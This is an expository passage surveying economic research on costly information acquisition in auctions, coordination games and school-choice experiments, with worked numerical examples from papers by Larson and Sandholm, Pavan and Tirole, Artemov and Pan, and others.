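In a second-price auction, bidders who know their own values have no reason to find out what the item is worth to anyone else. A bidder who must pay a lot to learn her own value can have a reason, because spending a little to learn about a rival's value can show whether learning her own is worth the cost.

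Two delivery companies, North and South, are bidding for a job in a second-price auction. North knows whether the job is worth 20 or 5 to it, and South thinks the two are equally likely. The job is worth either 10 or 0 to South, again with even odds, and South must spend 1 on planning a route to find out which. It cannot do the job without a plan, so it bids 0 if it has none. South can also spend 0.2 to find out what the job is worth to North.

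| What South does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Plans its own route, then bids | 0.25 × 5 − 1 = 0.25 |
| Checks North first, and plans only if North's value is 5 | 0.5 × (2.5 − 1) − 0.2 = 0.55 |

South does best by investigating its competitor first. If North's value is 20, South saves the cost of a plan that could not have won the job.

Larson and Sandholm, in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, found that bidders may work on estimating their rivals' values in equilibrium in all four standard auctions. This is unsurprising in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, and in a Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone accepts it. In both, even bidders who know their own values want to guess how little they can pay and still win. In second-price and ascending auctions, bidders investigate their rivals' values only because thinking is costly.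 If thinking is free up to a deadline, they found that bidders for a single item in these two formats work only on their own values.

The problem survives in an ascending auction, even though South could watch what North does, because North stays in until the price reaches 5 whichever value it has. If North then drops out, the auction ends and South has bought the job for 5 without knowing whether it is worth anything. South must decide whether to plan before it learns anything from the bidding, so it still pays for the check. Anna could wait because she had two rivals, so the auction continued after Carla dropped out.

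### Four conditions that clash

In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm asked whether a better-designed sale could avoid these investigations. They considered mechanisms, meaning any set of rules for deciding who gets what and who pays, in which participants send messages only about their values. This includes sealed bids and the yes-or-no decisions of an ascending auction. They wanted four properties:

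| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Non-deliberative | The mechanism does not work out the participants' values for them |
| Deliberation-proof | In equilibrium, nobody spends resources on learning another participant's value |
| Non-deceiving | Nobody gains by sending a message that would make others rule out their true value |
| Sensitive | Each participant's behaviour can affect the outcome |

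Their theorem states that no such mechanism has all four properties in every situation. Each property is easy to get by giving up another. Awarding the job by lottery removes any reason to investigate or to lie, but then the companies' behaviour has no effect on the outcome. The organiser could instead collect everybody's data and do all the planning, but the companies would have to hand over their methods, costs and records, and the organiser would need enough computing power to plan for all of them.

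The delivery companies illustrate the dilemma behind the proof. In a sealed-bid auction, South pays to check North. To prevent this, the mechanism has to let South know whether North is a strong competitor before South starts planning. Suppose North reports its value to the mechanism, which passes the report on to South. If North's value is 5 and it reports this truthfully, South plans a route. South then wins half the time, and North gets the job for nothing the other half, so North's expected gain is 2.5. If North claims that its value is 20, South gives up and bids 0, and North gains 5. North therefore lies, and the mechanism is no longer non-deceiving. If the mechanism instead passes on nothing that would change South's decision, South still pays to check North.

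The dilemma does arise in auctions like this one, but the theorem as stated seems too broad. Suppose the seller offers the job to North at a fixed price of 8 and, if North refuses, to South at 5. North accepts if its value is 20. If its value is 5, it has no reason to pose as a strong company, because it would have to pay 8 for a job worth 5 to it. South starts planning only when it receives an offer, and by then North's value is irrelevant. These fixed prices appear to satisfy all four conditions. Larson and Sandholm's proof assumes that a weak participant gains by posing as a strong one, which is false if it would then have to pay a high enough price.

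With fixed prices, however, nobody takes the job if it is worth 5 to North and 0 to South, even though North could have used it. Larson and Sandholm suggest relaxing one of the conditions, for instance by letting the mechanism advise participants when to hold off on thinking, or by paying those who can compute with little effort to do it for everyone.

### Separability

In *Informationally Simple Incentives*, Gleyze and Pernoud (2023) found a more general reason why people investigate each other. They call a mechanism informationally simple if nobody has an incentive to learn about other people's preferences. They prove that, apart from exceptional cases, a mechanism is informationally simple if and only if it meets a separability condition. This condition excludes most mechanisms of economic interest.

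Roughly, what a participant gains from knowing their own preferences must not depend on what others report. A second-price auction fails this condition because South gains 2.5 from knowing its own value when North bids 5, and nothing when North bids 20. South would therefore pay to learn which of the two North bids.

A lottery passes the test if it gives each company an even chance of being offered the job at a price of 5. If South has to plan before the draw, its plan is worth 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 whatever North's value is, so it has no reason to investigate North. South's decision can still affect the outcome, but the lottery may offer the job to the company that values it less. Fixed offers made in turn passed only because South could wait to plan. If South had to plan before the sale began, it would want to know whether North was likely to turn the job down.

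Gleyze and Pernoud give two reasons why this property matters. Without it, players cannot all have a dominant strategy in the full game of learning and then reporting, because the best thing to learn depends on the others. Auction theory also typically assumes that each participant's private information concerns only themselves, which fails if bidders investigate one another before the sale.

### What the seller loses

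*How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions* (Pernoud and Gleyze, 2023) models a second-price auction in which buyers can first learn something about their strongest competitor's value and then decide how precisely to learn their own. In equilibrium, buyers learn their own value in detail only if it lies in a similar range to that competitor's. They do not become fully informed even when information costs are tiny compared with the value of the item.

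This can hurt the seller. Suppose one bidder values an item at 100, and each of two others values it at 20 or 80 with even odds. If the two weaker bidders know their values, at least one of them bids 80 three times out of four, and the price, which is the highest losing bid, averages 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65. But if they have discovered that their rival's value is 100, they have no reason to learn their own. Both bid their expected value of 50, and the price is 50. With only one weaker bidder, the price would equal that bidder's bid, which averages 50 whether or not the bidder learns the item's value. The seller therefore loses only when there are three or more bidders, and so more than one losing bid.

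Pernoud and Gleyze point to the American government's sale of broadcast spectrum licences in 1994 and 1995. The Los Angeles licence sold for $26 per resident, while less profitable licences sold for more, including Chicago's at $31. Pacific Telesis already operated in California, and its rivals knew that it intended to bid. Some observers argue that this discouraged the rivals from investigating the Los Angeles licence properly and led them to bid cautiously. The example fits the theory, but a rival that expected to lose might have bid low for other reasons.

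The model also changes some standard advice to sellers. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer showed that attracting one more bidder is worth more than setting the best possible reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. Pernoud and Gleyze find that the reserve price is worth more once there are enough bidders. Another competitor makes the others less willing to pay to learn their own values, while a reserve price protects the seller when uninformed losing bids are low. The best reserve price also rises with the number of bidders, whereas in the standard model it stays the same.

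A seller can also restore the incentive to learn by admitting only a random selection of interested buyers. If the bidder with a value of 100 might not get in, the other two have a reason to find out whether their own value is 20 or 80. Pernoud and Gleyze prove that random admission raises revenue when information costs are small compared with the value of the item, even though the seller sometimes turns away the strongest buyer. They suggest that the same reasoning may explain why companies up for sale often make bidders sign agreements not to reveal that they are taking part. A strong bidder would like to announce its interest to discourage its rivals from finding out what the company is worth to them.

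## Opponents and partners who choose how much to learn

In the two-bidder auction, one bidder's query made the other's worthless, so each hoped the other would make the query. Between partners, a query can instead become more valuable when the other partner makes it too. Both may then learn or both stay ignorant, depending on what each expects the other to do. *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition* (Pavan and Tirole, 2026) gives a general test for when this is possible.

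### When others expect you to learn

Suppose one firm makes electric cars and another makes chargers, and the market is equally likely to be good or bad. A firm that invests a while its partner invests b earns a(4 + b) − a² in a good market and ab − a² in a bad one. Each firm's investment therefore pays more when its partner invests more. Before investing, either firm can secretly pay to learn which market it faces. (The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from a supplement to Pavan and Tirole's paper.)

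If neither firm learns, both invest 2 and expect 4. If both learn, they invest 4 in a good market and nothing in a bad one, and expect 8 before paying for the information. The value of learning depends on the partner:

| The partner | Partner's investment (good, bad) | Firm's payoff if ignorant | Firm's payoff if informed | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not learn | 2, 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
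| Learns, but expects the firm not to | 3, 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| Learns, and expects the firm to learn too | 4, 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

If learning costs 2, there are two equilibria. In the first, both firms learn and each gets 6, while a firm that stopped learning would get 4. In the second, neither learns and each gets 4, while a firm that started learning would get 3. Both firms prefer the first equilibrium, but moving there from the second requires both to start learning.

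Pavan and Tirole call the underlying condition expectation conformity. It compares two patterns of learning, such as "neither firm learns" and "both learn", together with the actions that follow from each. It holds for a player if switching from the first pattern's learning to the second's is worth at least as much when the others follow the second pattern as when they follow the first. It holds here because learning is worth 4 to a firm when the other follows the second pattern and 1 when the other follows the first.

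The test works because both patterns have to be equilibria at the same cost of learning. If learning cost more than 4, a firm in the second pattern would stop, and if it cost less than 1, a firm in the first would start. A suitable cost exists only because 4 is at least as large as 1. Pavan and Tirole prove that, in general, some query costs make both patterns equilibria if and only if expectation conformity holds for every player. If no two patterns pass the test, the game has at most one equilibrium, whatever the costs. The test does not use the actual costs, so it cannot show whether they fall in the range that allows several equilibria.

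Expectation conformity has two parts. Unilateral expectation conformity is the effect of others expecting the player to learn, with their own learning held fixed. Increasing differences is the effect of the others learning more, with their expectations about the player held fixed. Pavan and Tirole change the expectation first, then the learning. For the two firms, changing the expectation first adds nothing, because an ignorant partner invests 2 whatever it expects. The whole rise from 1 to 4 therefore counts as increasing differences. If the partner's learning changed first, it would add 1.25, and the changed expectation would add the other 1.75.

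The buyer in the 2-or-3 market fails the test when her query is secret, because the answer is worth nothing to her if the seller expects her to learn and 0.25 if he does not. The two-bidder auction passes the test in both of its lopsided equilibria. In each, only one bidder asks, and asking is worth 0.25 to that bidder and nothing to the other.

Partners may also have several questions to choose from. Suppose each firm can ask three unrelated questions, at a cost of 1 each, and the answers are worth 2, 0.5 and 0.1 to a firm whose partner doesn't ask them. As in the table, each answer is worth four times as much when both firms are expected to have it, so the values become 8, 2 and 0.4. Both firms will ask the first question and neither will ask the third. They may both ask the second or both skip it, and they do better if they ask. Pavan and Tirole show that partners with the same costs learn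 the same amount in every equilibrium of this kind in which neither randomises. When one player's investment instead reduces the return on the other's, one player may ask more questions than the other, and their total payoff is highest in the equilibrium where the less informed player learns least.

### Contests in which learning is wasted

Two opponents each choose 1 or −1. An unknown sign, ω, is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each player's payoff is

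(own action − rival's action) × ω

The payoffs always add up to zero. A player who knows the sign matches it and gains 1 from their own action, compared with an average of 0 from guessing. The rival's action also affects the player's payoff, but the player cannot influence that action, so learning the sign is worth exactly 1 whatever the rival does.

Suppose learning also costs 1. If both players learn, their actions cancel out and each ends up with −1. A player who stopped learning would save 1 but lose 1 to the informed rival. If neither learns, each gets 0, and a player who started learning would win 1 but pay 1 to learn. Neither change makes the player better off, so both outcomes are equilibria. Pavan and Tirole call the one in which both players learn a "cognitive trap".

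The choice between these equilibria exists only at this exact price. At 1.01 nobody would learn, and at 0.99 both would. But the waste does not depend on such a coincidence. At a cost of 0.5, a player's payoffs are:

| | Rival does not learn | Rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Player does not learn | 0 | −1 |
| Player learns | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Learning raises a player's payoff by 0.5 whether or not the opponent learns, so both players learn and each gets −0.5, although each would get 0 if neither could learn. In a two-player zero-sum game, information never hurts the player who has it, but both players can lose from paying for it. A lower price reduces the loss here, unlike in the campaign game, where a cheaper survey could hurt the campaign that bought it.

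Pavan and Tirole prove that in two-player constant-sum games multiple equilibria always depend on indifference. If such a game has several equilibria, no player in any of them strictly prefers what they learn there to what they learn in another. To see why, let O and N be the plans from two equilibria, and let u(x, y) be Player I's payoff before query costs when Player I follows plan x and Player II follows plan y. The value to Player I of switching from O to N changes, when Player II makes the same switch, by

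[u(N, N) − u(O, N)] − [u(N, O) − u(O, O)]

Player II's payoffs are the negatives of Player I's, plus a constant that cancels out. The corresponding change for Player II is therefore the same number with the opposite sign, as with the two surveys in the campaign game.

The calculation ignores that players who change what they learn can also adjust their actions. That option can only make deviating more attractive, so the two measures of expectation conformity add up to zero or less. Two equilibria require both measures to be at least zero, so both must be exactly zero. The difference in learning costs must then equal the difference in value, and each player is indifferent.

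For finite games, the result also follows because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in a Socratic game with secret queries and constant-sum worlds. If a player can switch from one equilibrium plan to another and still be in equilibrium, the two plans must be equally good for that player.

The theorem does not extend to more players. Pavan and Tirole imagine four people in two pairs. Each pair plays a game with several strict equilibria, as the two firms do, and the other pair's payoffs offset its gains and losses. The four payoffs therefore have a constant sum, but players can still strictly prefer to learn what their partner expects them to learn.

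### Matching an unknown number and each other

Much of the economic research on this subject uses a game in which each player wants to choose an action close to an unknown number ω and also close to the other player's action. Pavan and Tirole write the payoff as

u_i = −(1 − β)(a_i − ω)² − β(a_i − a_j)²

The coordination weight β lies between −1 and 1. A positive β makes the actions strategic complements, so each player wants to choose a higher action when the other does. A negative β makes them strategic substitutes, so each wants to choose a lower action when the other chooses a higher one.

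The prior for ω is a bell curve with mean 0 and precision h, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Each player receives a signal s equal to ω plus an independent error, and can pay for greater precision t. The best action is

a_i = (1 − β) · E[ω | s_i] + β · E[a_j | s_i]

A player's best estimate of ω is k·s_i, where k = t/(t + h). Because the errors are independent, it is also the best estimate of the other player's signal. If the other player multiplies their signal by m, the best reply is to multiply one's own by k(1 − β + βm). When both signals are equally precise, both players use the same multiplier, so m = k(1 − β + βm), which gives

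m = (1 − β)t / [(1 − β)t + h]

With β = 0.5 and h = 1, raising both signals' precision from 1 to 4 raises this weight from 1/3 to 2/3. Someone who only wanted to estimate ω would use weights of 1/2 and 4/5. The players put less weight on their signals because each knows the prior mean but not the error in the other's signal.

The value of a better signal follows from the same steps. A player's ideal action moves by 1 − β + βm_j for each unit of ω, where m_j is the other player's weight. The remaining variance of ω is 1/(h + t), which falls from 1/2 to 1/5 when t rises from 1 to 4. The upgrade is therefore worth

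(1 − β + βm_j)² × (1/2 − 1/5)

| Value of upgrading from precision 1 to 4 | Complements (β = 0.5) | Substitutes (β = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The other keeps the old signal and expects no upgrade | 0.133 | 0.432 |
| The other keeps the old signal but expects the player to upgrade | 0.145 | 0.469 |
| The other upgrades and expects the player to do so too | 0.208 | 0.344 |

The second row is higher than the first in both columns. With complements, the other player expects the upgraded player to follow their signal more closely, and so raises their own weight from 0.33 to 0.39 to stay close to the upgraded player's action. With substitutes, the other player lowers their weight from 0.6 to 0.5 to keep away from that action, which lets the upgraded player follow ω more closely.

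The last row shows why the two cases differ. A player who upgrades responds more strongly to their signal, which makes knowing ω more valuable to someone who wants to match them and less valuable to someone who wants to differ. With complements, any upgrade price between 0.133 and 0.208 allows an equilibrium in which both players upgrade and another in which neither does. With substitutes, both upgrade only if the price is at most 0.344, and neither does only if it is at least 0.432. At a price of 0.4, one player upgrades and the other doesn't.

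Pavan and Tirole prove the general version for signals with normally distributed errors. Some cost functions allow several equilibria in which both players learn the same amount with complements, but none allows more than one such equilibrium with substitutes.

The pattern changes if players spy on each other instead of studying ω. Suppose each player has a free private signal and can pay for a noisy copy of the other's. A partner who spies more relies less on their own signal and more on the copy they bought, so a copy of the partner's signal becomes less useful for predicting what the partner will do. Pavan and Tirole find that, with complements, one player's spying therefore makes spying less valuable to the other, while with substitutes it makes spying more valuable.

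### Large and small purchases of information

Earlier papers seemed to disagree about whether complements lead to several equilibria. *Knowing What Others Know* (Hellwig and Veldkamp, 2006; final version 2009) showed that people who want to do what others do also want to know what others know. It found several equilibria when players must either buy a signal or do without it. *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games* (Myatt and Wallace, 2012) let players choose how much attention to give each source of information, and found only one equilibrium in which actions are proportional to signals.

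The example with β = 0.5 and h = 1 reconciles them. Suppose precision costs 0.0625 per unit. An upgrade from 1 to 4 then costs 0.1875, which is between 0.133 and 0.208, so players who can choose only 1 or 4 have two symmetric equilibria, one at each level. If they can choose any precision, the only symmetric equilibrium is at 2. A player would choose about 1.67 if their partner had a precision of 1 and expected them to have the same, and about 2.33 if that shared level were 4.

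The reason is that a small increase in precision is worth less to someone who already knows a lot. Hellwig and Veldkamp's formula for the value of one more small unit, when everyone has precision t, is

[(1 − β) / ((1 − β)t + h)]²

In the example, the value of the next unit of precision is 1/(t + 2)². The partner's learning raises this value, but the player's own learning lowers it by more, so it falls as both learn more. If the cost of the next unit stays the same or rises, value and cost can be equal at only one level of precision. A player who has to jump from 1 to 4 cannot stop at that level.

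Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp (2012), in *Information Choice Technologies*, compare several ways of buying information within one model with many players. If players must either learn ω exactly or learn nothing, several equilibria are possible when actions are complements and the cost of learning is between (1 − β)²/h and 1/h (0.25 and 1 in the example). At a cost of 0.49, for instance, there is an equilibrium in which everyone learns, one in which nobody does, and one in which four-sevenths of the players do. In the third, if slightly more players learned, learning would become worth more than it costs and the others would want to learn too.

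Even with small purchases, there can be more than one equilibrium if everyone can buy the same information. Hellwig and Veldkamp compare buying such information to reading a newspaper. An article helps a reader estimate ω, but it helps predict what others will do only if they have read it too. With β = 0.5, an article that others have skipped is worth a quarter as much as one they have read, because ω by itself has half the weight in the reader's ideal action and the losses are squared. At a price of 0.0625 per unit, and with no other signals, any amount of reading that gives a precision between 1 and 3 is then an equilibrium, because players stop where they expect others to stop.

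In Myatt and Wallace's model, players may read the same report, but each makes their own errors in interpreting it. More attention gradually reduces those errors, so the value of reading further does not fall suddenly at the point where the others stopped. The players attend only to the clearest sources, even if those sources are not very accurate, and to fewer of them when coordination matters more. A report that is precise but hard to understand is a poor guide to what other readers will do. In *Clarity trumps content*, Banerjee, Qu and Zhao tested this with two equally informative sources, one clear but less precise about the state and the other precise but less clear. As predicted, participants with strong incentives to coordinate neglected the less clear source.

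Players in a Socratic game choose queries from a finite list, so they buy information in discrete amounts. A long list of small, private queries resembles the continuous case, in which players can adjust how much they learn by any amount.

### When half an answer is poor value

There can also be several equilibria again if information becomes cheaper per unit as players buy more. *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities* (Amir and Lazzati, 2016) studies this case without assuming squared losses or normally distributed errors. Its players learn in secret and want to choose higher actions when others do and when the unknown state is higher. Firms that compete on price under uncertain demand can meet these conditions, as can countries in an arms race.

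Suppose a player who spends a fraction x of a budget gets a report that is accurate with probability x² and random otherwise. For any fixed plan, the expected payoff rises in a straight line with the probability of accuracy. The payoff from the best plan at each probability therefore curves upwards, like the line of best choices in Skyrms's graph. Half the budget buys a one-in-four chance of an accurate report, and so at most a quarter of the full report's value. Either spending everything or spending nothing is therefore always better.

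Amir and Lazzati prove that, with such increasing returns, players need only choose between the best and worst signals available. Everyone buying the best signal is an equilibrium if the gain from it covers its cost when the others buy it too, and everyone buying the worst is an equilibrium if the gain from the best does not cover its cost when the others buy the worst. Both conditions can hold at once, as they did for the two firms. In some games, one player buys the best signal while another buys the worst.

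They assume that each additional unit of spending improves a signal's accuracy by more than the last, until the budget runs out. This is restrictive, as they acknowledge, because further research often adds less and less. They reply that producing information often involves fixed costs and that sellers may offer discounts for larger purchases, both of which favour extreme choices. Their method does not appear to work when players can see how much the others have spent on learning.

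### A second opinion before a joint venture

All these players decide what to learn before they have any private information. In practice, people often have some already, and it affects whether they want more. In *Coordination with sequential information acquisition* (Liao and Szkup, 2026), each player gets a free private signal and can then buy another. The players choose whether to take a risky action, which succeeds if conditions are favourable enough or enough people take it. The model can describe bank runs and currency crises.

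For example, suppose investors must decide whether to back a project of unknown quality θ. It succeeds if θ plus the share of investors who back it is at least 1. Backers gain 1 if it succeeds and lose 1 if it fails, and those who stay out get 0. Any project with θ between 0 and 1 would succeed if everyone backed it and fail if nobody did. In equilibrium, a project succeeds only if θ is at least 1/2, so those with θ between 0 and 1/2 fail for lack of coordination.

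Liao and Szkup prove that this threshold does not depend on the price, precision or number of signals that investors can buy. The reason is easiest to see when the gain and the loss are equal, as here, because an investor then backs the project if θ is more likely to be above 1/2 than below it. When θ is exactly 1/2, errors in either direction are equally likely, so half the investors back the project however much they have learned. Better information still helps more investors choose correctly when θ is further from the threshold. The result is exact only if investors initially consider every value of θ equally likely, but it is a good approximation if their prior is weak.

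Investors buy a second signal if their first left them unsure. Someone who wanted as many projects as possible to succeed would instead have only those who would otherwise stay out buy one. Some of them would then decide to invest, and nobody already willing to invest would be put off. More than half the investors would back a project with θ = 1/2, so somewhat weaker projects could also succeed. Coordination failures would disappear as the number of available signals grew. But Liao and Szkup find that policymakers could not apply this rule unless they could see each investor's private information.

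## What students and firms do when they can pay to learn their payoffs

The models so far assume that players can work out what an answer is worth to them and will pay up to that amount. Experimenters can test this in a laboratory, where they set the payoffs and therefore know what each answer is worth. Many of these experiments concern school choice, because families do a lot of research before they rank schools. New York City's directory of public high schools, for example, runs to 600 pages (Chen and He, 2020, *Information Acquisition and Provision in School Choice*).

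### Why a student's chances matter

New York breaks ties between school applicants with a lottery. In 2022, after a campaign by parents, the city began telling families their lottery numbers before they applied. One argument for the change was that it would help families decide which schools to look into. Artemov and Pan (2026), in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, tested this idea on 180 people in a laboratory at the University of Melbourne.

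In one game, three students take turns choosing between two schools, in an order set by lottery. School A has one seat and pays 30 Australian dollars. School B has room for everyone and pays each student either 40 or 10, with equal probability and independently of the others. Before choosing, a student can pay to learn what B would pay them.

School B pays 25 on average, so an uninformed student takes School A if it is still available. A student who learns that B pays 40 takes B instead and gains 10. This happens half the time, so learning B's payoff is worth 5 to a student who is certain that A will be available. If A is taken, the student ends up at B either way, so the information is worth nothing. The value of a query about B is therefore 5 times the probability that A is still available.

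That chance depends on what the students ahead have learned. An uninformed student at the front of the queue always takes A, while an informed one leaves it free half the time. A student who learns therefore helps those further back and gives them more reason to learn too.

Artemov and Pan compared three rules about what students know of their place in the queue before they decide whether to pay:

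| Treatment | What students know | Value of the query if the others all learn | Value if none of the others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Their exact place | 5 (first), 2.50 (second), 1.25 (third) | 5 (first), 0 (second and third) |
| Coarse | Whether they are in the first two or last | 3.75 (first two), 1.25 (last) | 2.50 (first two), 0 (last) |
| Unknown | Nothing | 2.92 | 1.67 |

In theory, telling students less can make them better off as a group. Suppose a query costs 3. Under Known, only the first student learns, and the three payoffs total 84.50 on average. Under Coarse, there is an equilibrium in which the first two students both learn, because each thinks they may be first. The second student pays 3 for an answer worth 2.50, losing 0.50, but their query gives the third student a one-in-four chance of a seat worth 5 more than B's average, a gain of 1.25. The total rises to 85.25.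 Under Unknown, nobody learns, and the total is 80.

### What people offered to pay

Artemov and Pan measured what an answer was worth to each subject. They showed subjects a list of prices from $0.20 to $6 and asked at which price they would stop buying. The computer then drew one of the prices, and subjects bought the answer at that price if the price was below their stopping point. As in a second-price auction, subjects had no reason to misstate the answer's worth to them.

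The subjects made these offers in three settings. They first played with two robots and could see whether each one chose to learn. Then they played with other people and saw only what a query would cost those people. Finally, they played alone, and the experimenters told them the probability that A would be available.

In the games with robots, students offered too little on average under all three treatments, though under Known the shortfall was significant only at the 10 percent level. They understood that a better place in the queue made the answer more valuable. Under Known, students at the front offered about 2.40 more than those at the back, after adjusting for curiosity and background. In theory, the gap should average about 4.70 over the situations they faced.

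They had more trouble with the effect of other people's learning. Only 19 percent of subjects under Unknown consistently offered more when a student who might be ahead of them learned, compared with 33 percent under Coarse and 40 percent under Known. Most of the others reacted inconsistently or not at all. In the games with people, subjects correctly predicted how many of the other two would learn about 40 to 44 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

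Artemov and Pan then calculated what every possible group of three subjects would have earned from the offers they made in the games with people. When all queries cost 3, the totals were:

| Treatment | Predicted total payoff | Total payoff from subjects' offers |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 84.50 | 81.39 |
| Coarse | 85.25 | 80.79 |
| Unknown | 80.00 | 79.87 |

Telling students less no longer had an advantage. The difference between Known and Coarse is not significant at these costs, but Known did better in 26 of the 27 combinations of costs that Artemov and Pan examined, and significantly better in 13. All 27 comparisons use the same subjects' offers, so they are not separate tests. Artemov and Pan conclude that schools should tell applicants their exact priority early enough to guide their research.

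They attribute the result to subjects making fewer mistakes when they know their place. The evidence for this is mixed. Subjects under Known responded better to other people's learning, but the overall size of their errors in valuing the answer did not differ significantly between treatments. Errors of the same size may simply matter more under Coarse. At a cost of 3, the first student under Known can undervalue the answer by almost 2 dollars and still buy it, whereas under Coarse an error of 0.75 is enough to stop either of the first two from buying.

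An earlier experiment also supports telling students where they stand. In Hakimov, Kübler and Pan (2023), *Costly information acquisition in centralized matching markets*, subjects paid to compare universities that all ranked applicants by the same exam. In one version, subjects chose in order of their exam rank and could see which universities still had places before paying for any comparison. They spent less on information, got into universities they liked more, and strayed less often from the best way to search than when everyone submitted a ranking of universities at once.

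Publishing the previous years' admission scores helped less, and mainly when comparisons were expensive. In a second version of the experiment, it reduced spending without significantly raising net payoffs. Old scores can also predict new ones poorly. Hakimov and colleagues cite data from Ghana in which the correlation between schools' admission scores in successive years was 0.84 overall but only 0.37 among less selective schools.

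### Paying for an answer that cannot matter

In one round, Artemov and Pan told subjects that School A would certainly be full, which made the answer worthless. About 17 percent still offered to pay for it.

Artemov and Pan use these offers to measure curiosity. Subjects who offered more in this round also tended to offer more in the games with robots, and their offers there were further from the correct value. But curiosity raises offers, so it cannot explain why the average offer was too low.

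### Experiments that found too much learning

Chen and He found the opposite error. In the games in their 2020 paper, three students compete for three schools with one seat each. School A is worth 100 points to everyone and School C is worth nothing. School B is worth 110 points with probability 1/5 and 10 otherwise, independently for each student. One hundred points were worth one US dollar. Subjects named the most they would pay for information, up to 15 points, and bought it if a randomly drawn price was lower.

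The value of learning about B depends on how the system assigns seats. Under deferred acceptance, students in this game effectively choose in lottery order. Learning about B helps a student only if B is worth 110 and the student chooses first, when it gains them 10 points. Learning about B is therefore worth 1/5 × 1/3 × 10, or about 0.67 points.

Immediate acceptance gives a school's seats first to the students who ranked it first. Suppose the other two students are uninformed and rank A first. A student who learns that B is worth 110 can rank it first and be certain to get it. Ranking A first would give the student an equal chance of 100, 110 or 0, which averages 70. Learning B's value raises the student's payoff by 40 points a fifth of the time, so it is worth 8 points. If the others learn too, it is worth only 5.2 points, because they may also rank B first.

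Chen and He also offered some subjects information about what B was worth to the other students.

| Information for sale | Assignment rule | Value in theory (points) | Average offer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own value of B | Immediate acceptance | 5.2 to 8 | 6.56 |
| Own value of B | Deferred acceptance | 0.67 | 4.44 |
| Others' values of B | Immediate acceptance | 0 to 0.24 | 4.51 |
| Others' values of B | Deferred acceptance | 0 | 2.21 |

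Subjects offered far too much in every case but one, though 15 percent of them never offered anything. Chen and He report that Gretschko and Rajko (2015) also found too much learning among bidders who could pay to discover their own values before an auction. Gretschko and Rajko attributed this to bidders' desire to avoid regret.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Artemov and Pan suggest that training may explain why their subjects offered less. Before stating what they would pay, the subjects had played 15 practice rounds, in which they bought too many answers at first and gradually fewer. Chen and He's results support this. Under deferred acceptance, subjects offered an average of 3.16 points to learn their own values if they had first played ten rounds with free information, and 5.72 if they had not. But even the experienced group offered nearly five times what the information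 was worth, and it is unclear why training would make people offer less than the information is worth instead of bringing their offers closer to its value.

Curiosity accounts for only part of the excess. Chen and He measured it by offering to sell subjects the outcome of a lottery after telling them what they had won. They estimate that curiosity contributed about a quarter of the average offer for information. Without that share, the offer for the answer worth 0.67 points would still be more than 3 points. The largest factor they report is conformity, their term for subjects offering more when they expected others to offer more. That expectation may not have caused the higher offers, because people often assume that others think as they do.

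The cost of information might also matter. Artemov and Pan note that in two earlier experiments, including that of Hakimov and colleagues, subjects learned too much when information was expensive and too little when it was cheap. Carelessness would produce the same pattern, because subjects can only err by not buying information when it is cheap enough that everyone should buy it, and by buying it when it is too expensive for anyone.

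Most of these results fit the simpler description that people respond too weakly to the value of information. In Chen and He's experiment, learning one's own value of B was worth at least 4.5 points more under immediate than under deferred acceptance, but the average offers differed by only 2.1 points. Offers were about right where the information was worth a moderate amount and too high where it was worth almost nothing. In Melbourne, the gap between the front and the back of the queue was about half what it should have been.

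The mistakes also cost participants little. In Chen and He's experiment, someone who offered 4.44 points for an answer worth 0.67 overpaid only when the random price fell between those two amounts, which happened a quarter of the time. The average loss was about half a point, or half a US cent, per round. People might think harder about a decision that affected several years of their education.

### What a laboratory leaves out

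In all these experiments, the experimenter decided what each school was worth, so a subject who paid to learn that School B was worth 40 could be certain of it. A student who visits a real school gets only an impression, which may be wrong, and the visit may change what the student wants from a school. The experimenter also told subjects what they might learn, how likely each answer was and what it would cost. The experiments therefore test whether people can judge what information is worth when they know these things, which real applicants rarely do.

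Records of real applications cannot easily fill the gap. According to Hakimov and colleagues, researchers usually observe neither students' search costs nor their preferences, so they cannot tell whether a student searched too much or too little. The records do show that students learn during the process. In New York, a considerable share of students who get their first-choice high school apply again for a different one. In Germany, students tend to rank a university programme higher if its offer arrives earlier, perhaps because they look more closely at programmes that have already accepted them.

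Better information also may not make students better off as a group. *Matching Under Preference Uncertainty* (Ho, 2025) gives a theoretical example in which learning more about their own preferences leaves some applicants worse off and none better off. Applicants who know more accept different offers, which changes who else can get in. Even complete information guarantees an efficient outcome only if all institutions rank applicants in the same order, as the schools in these experiments did.

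### Inferring what airlines knew from where they fly

*An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, by the economist Youngjae Jeong, uses data on where firms do business to estimate what they found out beforehand, which outsiders can seldom see.

In Jeong's model, two firms choose whether to enter a market, and a firm that stays out earns 0. The profit from entering depends on visible features of the market, on whether the rival enters, and on an amount the firm does not know, such as how many passengers a new route will attract. The firm can buy a signal of any accuracy about this amount. The price is λ times the expected reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If λ is 1 and a market is equally likely to be good or bad, a signal that is right 60 percent of the time costs 0.02, and one that is right 80 percent of the time costs 0.19.

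Like the buyer in *Learning Before Trading*, a firm pays only for a yes-or-no signal, in this case a recommendation to enter or stay out. Let P be the share of similar-looking markets that the firm enters, and v the profit it would expect from a particular one if it knew the hidden amount. The firm's best strategy is to enter that market with probability

P · e^(v/λ) / (P · e^(v/λ) + 1 − P)

If information is very expensive, this is close to P whatever v is, because the firm decides on visible features alone. If information is almost free, the firm enters when v is positive and stays out when v is negative.

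Jeong applied the model to 7,882 airline routes in the United States in 2010, treating the low-cost carriers as one firm and all other airlines as another. Low-cost carriers served 23 percent of the routes and the others 77 percent. The data include the population at each end of the route and each group's presence at the two airports, measured as a share of the routes flown from them. One group's airport presence affects the other group's profit only by making competition more or less likely, so the other group's response to that presence shows how much competition matters.

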